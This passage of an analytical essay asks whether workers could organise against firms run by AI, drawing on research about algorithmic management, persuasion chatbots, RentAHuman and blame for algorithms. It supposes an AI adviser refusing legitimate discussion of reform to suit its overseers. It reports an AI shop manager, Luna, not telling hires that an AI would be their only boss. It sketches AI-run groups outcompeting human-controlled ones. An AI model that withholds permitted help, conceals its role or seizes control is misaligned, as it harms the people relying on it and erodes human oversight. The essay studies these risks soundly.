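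*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which an artificial participant, a personalised bot, moved human participants' beliefs closer to the truth. About 70% of those who could follow the bot did so at least once, and over half of these followed it in all three rounds. But people might accept an inaccurate bot just as readily.

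### An honest adviser for everyone

The most hopeful argument about AI-mediated information came from a critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* in an online discussion. Suppose developers learn to build AI systems that reliably do what their users intend, which AI safety researchers call single-single alignment because it concerns one system and one person. People could ask such a system what would happen if a company or government adopted a particular structure. If it predicted that humans would lose all control, people would choose a different structure.

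People wouldn't need to be public-spirited for this to work, because shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their own power. If an adviser warned a director that a reorganisation would leave the board with no influence, the director would have a selfish reason to vote against it. They might let AI systems run an organisation from day to day, but they would insist that the systems be honest with whoever held formal control. If things started to go badly, they could vote to change the systems.

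The critic also argued that not everyone would have to listen to good advice. Some institutions might deceive the people who nominally controlled them, but the rest of society would have working advisers and could take those institutions to court. People who ignored good advice might lose their influence, but those who took it would keep theirs, so humanity would lose only some of its control. The critic still worried that a few people might use AI to seize power from everyone else, and allowed that problems requiring coordination could be an exception.

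The authors replied that the critic overestimated how much control powerful people already have. A prime minister or chief executive gets status and money from the job, but often ends up serving the institution's needs more than directing it. The authors also doubted that an AI adviser would be free to help. It might tell a user that people were losing their influence and that only drastic reform of the government would stop this. But it might then refuse to discuss how to bring about the reform, because its overseers answered to that government.

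Their main reply was about competition between two groups, each made up of people and AI systems. People in the first group ask their AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while people in the second add the condition that humans stay in charge. The authors expect the first group to win, with its humans no longer in control. The second group could get perfect warnings from its adviser and still lose. Even stopping to ask for advice could take too long if AI systems can simulate in seconds a meeting that would take people hours.

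I think the critic was right to ask why both groups couldn't survive. The answer depends largely on how much human control disadvantages a firm. A firm that gave up 2% of its profits to keep people in charge could probably last for decades, but one that took a week to make decisions its rivals made in a minute probably couldn't.

This dispute is mostly about people who already have power. A board's advisers could keep the board in control and still leave the warehouse staff with no say. The critic made an exception for problems that require coordination, and the workers face such a problem.

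Even a perfectly loyal adviser would run into the free-rider problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 workers, striking cost each worker far more than they could expect to gain. If each worker had an adviser that served only their financial interests, all 1,000 advisers would truthfully explain that nobody ran the company any more, and then recommend staying at work.

The advisers could do more if they communicated with one another. Each worker could privately tell an adviser, "I'll strike if at least 600 others will." The advisers could compare these conditions and announce a result only when enough workers had agreed. This would work like a strike ballot that never closes, and nobody would have to go first. Some workers might still pledge to strike and then stay at work. Workers would also need to be sure their employer couldn't read the pledges.

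### Using AI to organise

Before workers can pledge anything, they have to agree on a demand, and Offe and Wiesenthal thought this was harder for workers than for owners. AI may be able to help workers agree faster. Tessler and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), tested an AI mediator that turned people's written opinions into a group statement, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those written by human mediators. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions, Even When Transparently Disclosed as AI* (2025) found that a bot can widen a debate even when people are told it is AI.

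A mediator like this could consult a thousand warehouse workers in an evening. It would also have some power over the outcome, as the union leaders in Myanmar did, because it would choose the words.

AI can also get people to act on opinions they already hold. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

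Focusing on information about the issue was among the chatbots' best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting petition signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and mixing all the strategies added 23.7. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with a petition, but got signatures mainly from people who already supported it.

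This should interest a union, because it most needs to move workers who privately agree but haven't acted. A chatbot could talk to every member of a large union in a day. But these participants were paid to have the conversation, and signing a petition takes a minute, while a strike can cost a month's pay. Chatbots that mobilise supporters well may also be no help with organising, as Holgate and colleagues use the word.

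Human organisers may keep an advantage over AI in persuading workers. The debaters and canvassers who lost to AI were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI might not beat someone the listener already knows and trusts. A union might therefore do better to use AI to prepare a respected crane driver for a difficult conversation with other drivers than to have AI message them directly.

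### Who controls the adviser?

Employers can buy the same tools, and their job is easier because they only need workers to carry on as usual, while a union needs them to take a risk together. Employers also know who all their workers are, can message them during paid hours, and can usually spend more. Cheap persuasion could still narrow the gap, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest it might for small charities and grassroots campaigns. A union that could never have afforded a hundred organisers gains more from a chatbot than a company with a communications department does.

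Equal access wouldn't make the contest fair, however, because the company that supplies the AI could decide which positions the AI will argue for. The supplier might have no stake in a dispute over holiday pay, but it would have a large one in a dispute over whether AI should run firms, especially if it had itself become AI-run. It might also favor employers because they are likely to be bigger customers than unions.

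A chatbot on a worker's own phone is the most promising source of advice, because the worker can switch to a competitor. Velez and colleagues found that even restrained, hidden persuasion made people less willing to keep using their chatbot, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to avoid it. This protection weakens if there are only a few suppliers and they all benefit from the same omissions.

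Workers could test the advice they get from AI. Every month, a union could ask the company's assistant and several outside chatbots the same twenty questions, using different workers' accounts, and post the answers in the canteen. Differences between the answers would help reveal omissions that workers could miss if they used only one chatbot. The results would also become common knowledge, because everyone would see the same sheet.

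The outside chatbots would still lack the most important facts. They could explain how a firm might lose human control, but they would have no record of whether the executives at a particular firm read the recommendations they approve. The firm's own systems hold that record, and the firm controls access to it.

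## Does fragmented work under algorithmic managers prevent organisation?

Workers who understand what is happening at their firm, and have a chatbot to help them draft a demand, still have to find each other. The ten workers at the depot could meet in the canteen and agree on what to do, but a courier who starts work by opening an app has nowhere like that to meet colleagues and may not know the name of anyone else who works for the company.

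### How work becomes fragmented

Couriers managed by an app have separate contracts and often separate pay. If the app offers each of them a different price for the same trip, they have no common wage to defend and can't easily tell who is doing badly. The company can also replace a courier within hours, so a walkout by a few mostly creates openings for others.

High turnover does similar damage even where everyone works under one roof. Suppose that each month organisers win over a share $a$ of the workers who don't yet support them, while a share $q$ of all workers leave and make way for newcomers who have heard nothing about the union. Support, $s$, stops growing when the gains equal the losses, or $a(1-s) = qs$, which gives

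$$s = \frac{a}{a+q}$$

If organisers win over 10% of the unconvinced each month, support settles at about 83% when 2% of the staff leave each month, but at about 45% when 12% leave, however long the campaign lasts. McAlevey advised organisers to wait for at least 65% support, which at the higher turnover would require winning over more than 22% of the unconvinced every month. These numbers are illustrative, but the New York Times reported in 2021 that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150% a year, or 12.5% a month.

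The law can also be an obstacle. The main US labour law gives employees the right to bargain collectively but excludes independent contractors, and self-employed people who agree on a minimum price may break competition rules meant to stop firms from fixing prices. Whether couriers and drivers can legally bargain together therefore depends largely on whether they count as self-employed, and courts disagree. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* describes three rulings on Uber. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company tightly controlled their routes and fares. France's top court reversed its earlier position in July 2025 after Uber changed its app, and an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled against similar drivers in January 2026.

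Close control by AI might help workers organise. JURIST points out that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the argument that the person doing it is an employee. Some states have acted without waiting for the courts. Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers a route to unionise in 2024, and California passed a law with the same aim in 2025.

Most workers who do have the right to join a union don't use it. About 130 million US workers have no union representation, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, notes that the number of represented workers in 2025 was the highest since 2009, but this partly reflects growth in employment. Among physical workers, US union membership has recently been around 15% in transport and warehousing, 10% in construction and 8%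 in manufacturing, well above the rate on farms and in restaurants.

About 22% of British employees belong to a union, compared with roughly two-thirds in Sweden and one in ten in France. Yet collective agreements cover nearly all French employees, because the state extends them to whole industries. French unions also regularly bring out far more strikers than they have members. Low membership therefore suggests weak associational power, but it doesn't show whether people will stop work.

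### Management by software

Algorithmic management is the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, rate or dismiss workers. In a warehouse, the software might forecast tomorrow's orders and decide how many people to call in. Each worker then uses a handheld scanner that shows which item to pick and which shelf it is on. The software uses the scans to time each task and compares the times with a target.

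The US Senate's HELP Committee, which is responsible for labour, described how Amazon monitors its workers. The company expects them to finish each task within a set time and limits the time they spend off task. It tracks both daily, has junior managers audit workers, and disciplines those who are too slow.

Less intensive forms of algorithmic management are common. In a 2024 survey of 1,273 US workers, 69% reported some electronic monitoring and 40% said automated tools at least partly decided their schedules or tasks (cited in Hertel-Fernandez, 2026, *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*).

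A system that tracks idle time can hinder organising without anyone intending it to, because five minutes spent talking to a colleague about a union may be recorded as idle time. Workers in Amazon's robotic warehouses in Britain told researchers that they felt more isolated, which makes unionising harder, according to 404 Media's *Amazon’s AI Warehouses Isolate Workers and Hinder Union Organizing, New Report Finds*. Fairwork, an Oxford research group that helped produce the underlying report, adds in its own summary that problems with representation predated the robots.

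Employers can also deliberately use the data against unions. Hertel-Fernandez cites surveys of union organisers about elections in which private-sector workers voted on whether to unionise. Employers used automated management or surveillance tools against the union in 14% of these elections in 1999–2003 and in 32% in 2016–2021. In its white paper *Who's Got the Power?*, the privacy group EPIC calls this "algorithmic unionbusting".

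US law is stricter about a manager who spies on a union meeting than about software that watches everybody all day. Mignucci (2025), in *Extraordinary Times, Extraordinary Measures*, explains that routine monitoring isn't an unfair labour practice because it isn't "out of the ordinary". Mignucci thinks this is a mistake, because routine monitoring discourages organising at least as much as a manager who reads emails for hints of a union campaign, which has long been illegal. Under this test, a company that watches its workers constantly is less likely to be found in violation than one that starts watching when a union appears.

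### Amazon at Bessemer

The most detailed account of these tools in a union campaign is *Weaponizing the Workplace* (2025), by Teke Wiggin, a sociologist at Northwestern University. Wiggin studied Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where workers voted in 2021 on whether to join a retail union. The study draws on dozens of interviews with workers and on records from the National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections.

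According to Boguslaw (2025), who reported on the study for The American Prospect, Amazon used the devices that assigned work to campaign against the union. The devices displayed anti-union messages and questions that workers believed were meant to identify union supporters. Anti-union messages also appeared in an app that workers couldn't switch off because they needed it for shift changes, overtime and pay records. During compulsory meetings about the union, staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records.

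Amazon also made the job more pleasant by enforcing quotas less strictly and no longer dismissing people automatically for missing them, a tactic Wiggin calls "algorithmic slack-cutting". It could do this by changing a setting, then change it back after the vote, whereas a human manager who had bullied people for years would have trouble becoming kind in a week.

In one concession, Amazon filled the warehouse floor with human personnel managers after the union complained that the almost fully automated personnel system was robotic and unresponsive. So workers had noticed that they couldn't reach a person, and the threat of a union was enough to make Amazon bring people back, at least until the election was over.

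Outside the warehouse, workers had joined Facebook groups to share complaints and ways to get around the tracking system. Amazon monitored more than 43 of these groups, most of them nominally private, for complaints and plans for strikes or protests. Posts about such plans are the kind that Chinese censors were most eager to remove.

The National Labor Relations Board counted 738 votes for the union and 1,798 against. Only about half of the 5,876 eligible workers returned a ballot. One defeat can't show that the surveillance and discipline system is highly effective, though Boguslaw takes it as proof. Amazon also campaigned in many ordinary ways, and some workers may just not have wanted this union.

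Later votes also make the software look less decisive. The board ordered a second election, and *The Amazon Bessemer union election is going into overtime* reported a March 2022 count of 993 against the union and 875 for it, with 416 disputed ballots. Support among the counted votes had risen from 29% to 47% in a year, at the same warehouse and under much the same management system. In 2022, workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island, New York, won their union election outright.

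Winning their election didn't get the roughly 5,500 Amazon workers on Staten Island a contract. More than two years later, Amazon still refused to bargain with them, according to Michigan Public (2024). At Bessemer, a judge ordered a third vote in November 2024 after finding that managers had broken the law, but WBHM's *Amazon workers in Alabama will have third labor union vote* reports that the findings covered only four of more than a hundred managers. Legal disputes contributed more to these delays than algorithms did, and given Amazon's high turnover, most of the people who voted in 2021 had probably left before the outcome was settled.

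### A shop with an AI manager

At Amazon, people chose to use the software against the union, but at Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, the AI manager Luna does the hiring itself. It advertised on Indeed, read applications and held interviews. According to SFist, Luna didn't tell its first two hires up front that an AI would be their only boss. One of them, Felix Johnson, asked whether the interview process would ever involve a human, and Luna replied that it wouldn't. It then failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute.

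The dismissal in August 2026 showed how much a worker's job could depend on the system's memory. Luna had written a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal warning, then lost track of it for weeks, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna recommended that a human tell the worker about the dismissal. Andon Labs replayed the situation with other AI models and found that the most advanced would also have dismissed the worker, while weaker ones hesitated more.

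Nobody at the shop protested. The colleague who spoke to Pirate Wires thought the dismissed worker was unreliable and strange to work with, and was more worried that Luna wasn't making the shop any money. This is a single case, in an unusually easy job with guaranteed pay. Still, workers have little reason to unite if their manager dismisses only colleagues they are glad to lose.

Johnson and the others knew they had an AI boss once they had started, and they could find out that Andon Labs was their legal employer. They also knew one another. The baristas in Stockholm went further and displayed their AI manager's silly purchases on a shelf, the "Hall of Shame" that Willison described. From the shelf, each barista could see that the others found the manager ridiculous too, and an AI manager can't easily stop people who work at the same counter from laughing at it.

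### Half a million people for hire

RentAHuman, a website that two software developers launched in February 2026, lets AI agents buy single tasks from people. An agent searches a directory by location, skill and hourly rate, then contacts someone directly or posts a "bounty" that anyone can apply for (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). The worker does the task and uploads evidence, usually a photo, and the site releases the payment. According to Semafor, one agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to bring more.

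Far more people want this work than there is work to do. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every public listing on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), and YeckehZaare collected another set on 31 May for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | People registered | Work on offer | Work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February (Mehta and Deshkumar) | 539,000 | 303 listings with 12,049 places | 37 listings marked completed, 35 of them with no place filled |
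| 11 March (Becher) | over 590,000 | 11,300 "active bounties" | at least 5,500 jobs, according to a co-founder |
| 31 May (YeckehZaare) | not given | 980 listings, more than half of all those collected already cancelled | not measured |

The March figure for work on offer probably counts places rather than listings. In February the site advertised "12,049 total bounties", which matched the number of places in the 303 listings, and a single listing could have 500 places for people to perform the same action on social media. YeckehZaare found 779 real tasks among the 981 records in the May collection, which also included advertisements and offers of services. One of the tasks was from a rival site, and 48.5% of the 779 required someone to act in the physical world. JURIST later reported the site's own count of sign-ups, which was more than 776,000.

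It is also unclear how many of the buyers are AI agents. In February about a third of the listings came through channels built for software, but the site labelled them all as coming from a human. Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that workers have no reliable way to tell whether a person, an AI agent or an automated script is hiring them. By May only 72 of the 779 tasks were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and buyers may have chosen the labels themselves.

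Workers, by contrast, often have to identify themselves. About 31% of the tasks in May required proof of identity, and 19% required repeated check-ins. Tasks labelled as coming from agents more often involved physical action (75% against 45%). But those 72 listings came from only 20 names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis to test.

An agent can also divide a job so that nobody who works on it understands it. In an example from JURIST, one person notes when someone leaves a building, a second photographs another address and a third records which car is parked outside a house. None of them knows that they are helping to stalk someone. The same method could hide a legal project and the fact that no human was running it. The three workers would never meet or know of anything they had in common.

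A strike on RentAHuman would be hopeless at present because about fifty people are registered for every opening, so when one person refuses a task, someone else can take it. This could change if agents came to depend on people in particular places. An agent that needs someone at a mine in northern Chile within the hour can't use most of the half a million people signed up around the world. If only five live near enough, they could find out about one another quite quickly.

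The site shows that someone can build a labour market in which workers know neither their employer nor their colleagues, and that hundreds of thousands of people will sign up for it. But it is too small and too full of publicity stunts to show how most people would work under AI.

### Scattered workers who organise anyway

Couriers and ride-hailing drivers often strike, so fragmentation does not make organising impossible. The Leeds Index, a database that researchers compile from news reports and other online sources, has recorded almost 2,000 protests by platform workers around the world since January 2017, according to WageIndicator's *The Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest*. These include strikes, demonstrations, court cases and "log-offs", in which workers turn off the app together.

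Leeds University Business School's *New insights into platform work* explains that the Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest classifies protests by who led them, with a category for groups that organised without a union. The index can't show what share of platform workers take part, and it misses anything that isn't reported in the news. According to the school's *Launching the Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest*, one speaker at the launch gave the example of workers' online networks, which matter a great deal but rarely appear as events.

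A log-off needs little organisation, as drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington showed in 2019. They waited for passengers in the same car park, so they could agree when to switch off their apps. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised the fare, and the drivers switched their apps back on.

Larger strikes need some way to reach workers who don't gather in the same place. Brazilian couriers, who keep in touch largely through messaging groups, stopped work in many cities on 31 March and 1 April 2025 to demand a minimum of 10 reais per delivery. In India, unions called delivery workers out on strike on 25 and 31 December 2025. They wanted better pay, an end to ten-minute delivery promises and protection against companies that block workers' accounts without a fair process. The head of the delivery company Zomato announced record orders for New Year's Eve, so the strike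 hardly disrupted the business. But the strikers got a concession through politics. In January 2026, after the labour minister stepped in, the grocery service Blinkit dropped the ten-minute promise from its advertising. In February 2026, Indian unions called ride-hailing drivers out on strike over minimum fares.

These cases suggest that scattered workers need ways to talk to each other, leverage over the company and outside help to organise. Most had somewhere to meet, even if only a car park or the pavement outside a busy restaurant, and a chat group that the company didn't run. Even a short stoppage could hurt the company, because a meal that arrives an hour late is worthless. Unions helped the workers in India, and courts helped in the Uber cases.

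Software's ability to apply one policy everywhere at once can also help workers. When an app cuts the rate for every courier in a city overnight, they all have the same grievance the next morning, and each can guess that the others share it. A company can avoid this by setting a separate rate for each worker. It can also learn from each protest. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed 37 managers of digital platforms and asked whether workers who resist algorithms inadvertently strengthen them. After a log-off like the one at the airport, for example, a company could program its software to ignore shortages in which fifty drivers go offline in one car park and return two minutes later.

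### What union contracts say about software

Unionised workers can get written rules about software. Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 US union members in January and February 2025 and found that 38% said their contract had at least one clause on automated management or surveillance. Another 42% didn't know, so the true share could be well above 38%. It could also be lower if some members misremembered, since he didn't read their contracts.

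The most common clause, reported by 23% of members, requires employers to tell workers before introducing such tools. Between 12% and 18% of members reported each of the other clauses, including the right to correct data and the right to dispute decisions based on it. Most members who reported any clause had only one or two.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which published the survey, reports large differences between unions. Clauses covered 46% of members in the United Auto Workers and 39% in the Teamsters, who represent many drivers and warehouse workers, but only 22% in the main union for grocery workers. Each percentage is based on fewer than 75 people. Hertel-Fernandez also found that clauses weren't most common in the industries with the most monitoring. Retail and manufacturing workers reported above-average monitoring, but their contracts were among the least likely to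 mention it.

Members were about seven percentage points more likely to report a clause if their union had prepared to strike during negotiations. The same was true if it had invited them to bargaining sessions. This doesn't prove that either tactic won the clause, since members who attend the sessions also know more about what the contract contains. Members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier reported such clauses most often, which is not what one would expect if unions were steadily catching up with the technology.

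Unions may do more to help workers notice algorithmic management than to help them control it. In the 2024 survey, unionised workers were 82% more likely than others to report that software regularly assigned their schedules and tasks. This may be because unionised workplaces use more of this software or because unions tell workers about it. Members with a relevant clause were also more likely to say they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs. However, about a quarter of members said they understood the tools but had no meaningful say in how their employer used technology.

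### Pay, conditions or control?

Most protests by platform workers are about money or legal protections, not about who runs the company. Umney et al. (2024), in *Platform labour unrest in a global perspective*, found two main kinds. In one, workers demand a larger share of the money by demonstrating or refusing to work, often without an established union. In the other, they try to defend or extend legal protections, more often through the courts and with a mainstream union.

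Some demands come closer to being about control. The Indian strikers objected to companies blocking accounts without a fair process, and the union at Bessemer complained that workers couldn't reach a person. Journalists have gone further. Their union, the NewsGuild, has between 85 and 90 contracts that mention AI, according to Axios. At Politico, where the contract required human oversight of AI used to gather news, reporters forced management into arbitration. They had an advantage over couriers because they could read what the AI had published and point to the mistakes.

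Many people sympathise with such demands. In polling for the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, more than nine in ten people supported most of its proposed rules for AI at work, which include transparency and accountability. However, the federation was testing its own programme, and respondents could support the rules without having to do anything to bring them about.

These demands usually start when the software harms someone. A courier whose account disappears wants a human to look at the case, and may not care who decides the delivery zones or whether the company opens in another city. Workers could win a human appeal against every bad decision and still leave every other decision to the software.

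European law now goes further than most strikers have asked for. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It also requires companies to give the people who oversee automated systems the authority to override those systems' decisions. But the directive covers only platform work, so it does not protect a warehouse picker who takes orders from the same kind of software.

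## Would cultural change leave workers unwilling to resist?

A warehouse picker who has no legal right to have a human overrule the software may not want that right. The last human manager might have had favourites and lost people's holiday forms, while the software treats everyone alike. Such workers could know that AI runs their company, and that their colleagues know it too, and still see no reason to resist.

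That could be a sensible judgement about two kinds of boss. But it could also come from a wider, gradual change in shared values that nobody chose and that leaves few people thinking humans should run things.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas, customs and values compete to spread, much as genes do. So far, every idea has needed people to remember it and pass it on. Useful ones, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that held them. Harmful ones spread too, but the damage was limited because a community ruined by its beliefs tended to lose out to others, and the beliefs disappeared with it.

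AI loosens this limit because it can create ideas, choose which ones people see, and pass them to other AI systems. An idea that AI systems readily repeat could then spread even if it did people no good. An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

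The Sydney chatbot did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them. People took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media.

The argument works best for ideas so harmful that the people who hold them can't function. People who accept their place can still function. Medieval peasants could believe that God had set a lord over them and still bring in the harvest, so the belief lasted for centuries with only people to spread it. An institution that needs physical workers has to keep them alive and fairly healthy, so the old limit on harmful ideas still partly applies. But that limit never protected anyone against ideas that make people content to take orders. For workers who still have leverage, the greater danger is probably that AI can write and test millions of such ideas.

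### How people learn not to object

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that a company can win open disputes, keep complaints off the agenda, or shape what people want so that they have no complaint to make. He thought the last was the most effective use of power because it prevents conflict from starting.

One of his examples was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago acted against the pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Gary depended on a single large employer, US Steel, which hardly needed to campaign because people already expected it to object.

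Lukes's theory is hard to apply because people whose wants have been shaped look exactly like people who are content. To tell them apart, one has to know what they would otherwise have wanted. That is fairly easy with pollution, since few people want to breathe it, but much harder with control of a company, which plenty of people have never wanted.

Lukes's student John Gaventa applied the theory to a poor Appalachian valley in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). A British-owned company had bought much of the valley's land in the late nineteenth century, and for long periods hardly anyone challenged the company. Gaventa argued that each defeat made another challenge less likely. People who kept losing stopped trying, then stopped talking about it, and their children grew up without hearing that things could be different. Gaventa called the result quiescence. Some residents overcame it in the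 1970s, when they began to protest with the support of new community groups.

If Gaventa was right, crushing a few strikes might be enough to keep workers from resisting an AI-run institution, even without clever propaganda. But defeat doesn't always discourage people. At Amazon's Bessemer warehouse, the union lost the first vote but did much better in the second.

### What quiet workers may be hiding

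The anthropologist and political scientist James C. Scott thought scholars were too quick to take silence for consent. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he argued that powerless people pretend to respect the powerful to their faces but say something quite different among themselves. This resembles Kuran's preference falsification, except that the people Scott describes tell each other what they think. They may therefore be closer to acting together than isolated workers who each believe they are the only one who minds.

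Scott lived in a Malaysian rice village in the late 1970s, when combine harvesters were taking paid work from the poor. Poor villagers resented the machines but did not revolt. They insulted rich farmers behind their backs and worked slowly, and groups of women tried to avoid planting rice for farmers who had hired the machines. The villagers couldn't stop the machines, and the boycott collapsed when the farmers threatened to bring in outside workers.

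Scott allowed that people might truly accept a low position in two situations. One is when they have a good chance of rising to power themselves, as a junior officer does. The other is when they are watched so closely, and kept so far apart, that they have nowhere to speak freely. An AI-run company can't offer its pickers much hope of becoming the AI manager, but it could easily isolate them, especially if they wear earpieces that pick up everything they say.

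### Telling acceptance from concealment

Researchers can measure opinions that people are afraid to admit. Suppose a union surveys 1,000 workers. Half of them see four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus "I would stop work to get human managers back." If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% of workers agree with the extra statement, and nobody can tell who they are. If only 10% had admitted this in a signed survey, most of the discontent was hidden.

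With typical answers from 1,000 people, the method would give the 40% figure a margin of error of about 12 points. It also detects only opinions that people know they hold, so a worker whose wants had been shaped in the way Lukes described would give the same answer as one who had thought the matter through.

To tell whether workers really accept AI managers or have only adapted to them, someone would have to change what the workers experience. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. If the fox wants the grapes again once they hang lower, it had only adapted to its situation. A company could move randomly chosen workers to a depot with human managers for six months and then let them choose where to stay. Workers who went back to the AI manager after trying both would be much better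 evidence of real acceptance than workers who had known nothing else.

### Is it harder to be angry with an algorithm?

Workers who do object still need a target for their anger. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) tests in eight studies whether people are less angry when software treats someone unfairly than when a person does.

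In the central study, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its screening process gave them low ratings. Some read that a human personnel specialist screened the applications, and the rest read that a self-learning algorithm did. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 among those who read about the human and 61 among those who read about the algorithm, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. This means that a random reader from the first group would be angrier than a random reader from the second about 62% of the time. Readers also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage.

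The first 240 people recruited for this study showed no significant difference, so the researchers enlarged the sample. Five further studies found significant differences of between 0.26 and 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest was in the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, so the typical effect may be fairly modest. Knowing about AI didn't remove the difference, and among 155 technology workers in Norway, it was wider for those who said they knew more about AI.

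A union, however, needs people to blame the company, and on this the results were less favourable to employers. Before participants had heard of any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that used an algorithm than at one that used a human screener (24 against 11). After they heard about it, outrage rose to 65 for the company with the algorithm and 60 for the one with the human screener, which wasn't a significant difference. But in another study, which included only men, participants thought a company less liable for intentional discrimination when an algorithm was responsible (49 against 67).

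Bigman and colleagues also found that when participants learned that a firm known for its hostility to women had programmed the algorithm, they were as outraged as they were at a human. Organisers could use this finding, since workers may likewise get angrier at a scheduling system if they know who chose its targets.

### Later results disagree

Other researchers have found similar effects in China. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*, Xu, Yu and Peng (2022) reported that people were less keen to punish an algorithm than a person for discrimination. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens, who assigned less blame for public-sector errors when AI had made or assisted the decision.

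Other research points the other way. In the Netherlands, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,483 people held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff, but less responsible if the public body had bought the algorithm instead of building it. Bigman also co-wrote a conference poster, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), which reported nearly the opposite of the earlier finding. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing.

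The studies may disagree partly because they asked people to judge different parties, and people seem ready to blame any humans who are still involved. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a discriminatory explanation for a decision increased blame for the AI system's developer and user but not for the system itself. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when that person's teammate was an AI rather than another human. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants who had to pay to punish someone for acting selfishly punished equally whether an AI or a human had advised the act.

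This is encouraging for organisers while a firm still has human managers, though workers could easily direct their anger at a supervisor who has no power to change anything. It is less encouraging for organisers at a firm where hardly any humans make decisions.

Onlookers may also react differently from victims. Bigman and colleagues mostly studied people whom the discrimination didn't affect, while Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, studied groups that had been discriminated against, including women, older adults and racial minorities. These groups did respond badly to the company, especially when the algorithm seemed to sort people into social groups as a human would, for example by treating a postcode as a sign of race.

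People harmed by a real algorithm have also protested. After England cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, a grading algorithm tended to lower the grades teachers had given state school students, while private school students were more likely to gain. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on bias, takes its title from a slogan the students shouted during days of protest. The government went back to the teachers' grades within a week. Unlike workers who lose control slowly, these students all got their grades on the same morning and knew to blame the government.

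### Why a little less anger could matter

Kelly argues that workers mobilise only after they see an injustice and blame somebody for it. In Granovetter's threshold model, a walkout depends on the few people willing to go first, who are presumably among the angriest. If the software's apparent neutrality calms a handful of them, everyone else may stay at work, even if average anger falls only modestly and most workers still disapprove.

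In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) put 382 workers under human, AI or mixed management in a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft. The workers made pickaxes while a manager's avatar watched, and their pay depended on the manager's ratings. The AI manager gave lower ratings, which cut wages by 40%, but its workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. They reacted less emotionally to a poor rating from the AI than to one from a person.

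Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation", since workers' anger normally helps stop bosses from cutting pay. But nobody in the experiment had to pay rent from those wages or spend years under the same manager. Couriers have repeatedly gone on strike when an app cut their rates, so workers outside the laboratory don't always stay calm.

The master's thesis *When AI Discriminates* (Akay, 2025) is the one direct attempt to measure whether weaker blame reduces willingness to act. In it, 337 people in Turkey and 342 in the United States each read a news report about discrimination against women by AI, discrimination against women by humans, or an unrelated subject. They saw the AI as less of a threat to women than the humans, but were about equally willing to donate, protest or sign a petition in both cases. The result is inconclusive because even the report about human discrimination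 didn't make people more willing to act than the unrelated report did. Without such an increase, the study can't show whether discrimination by AI would prompt less action.

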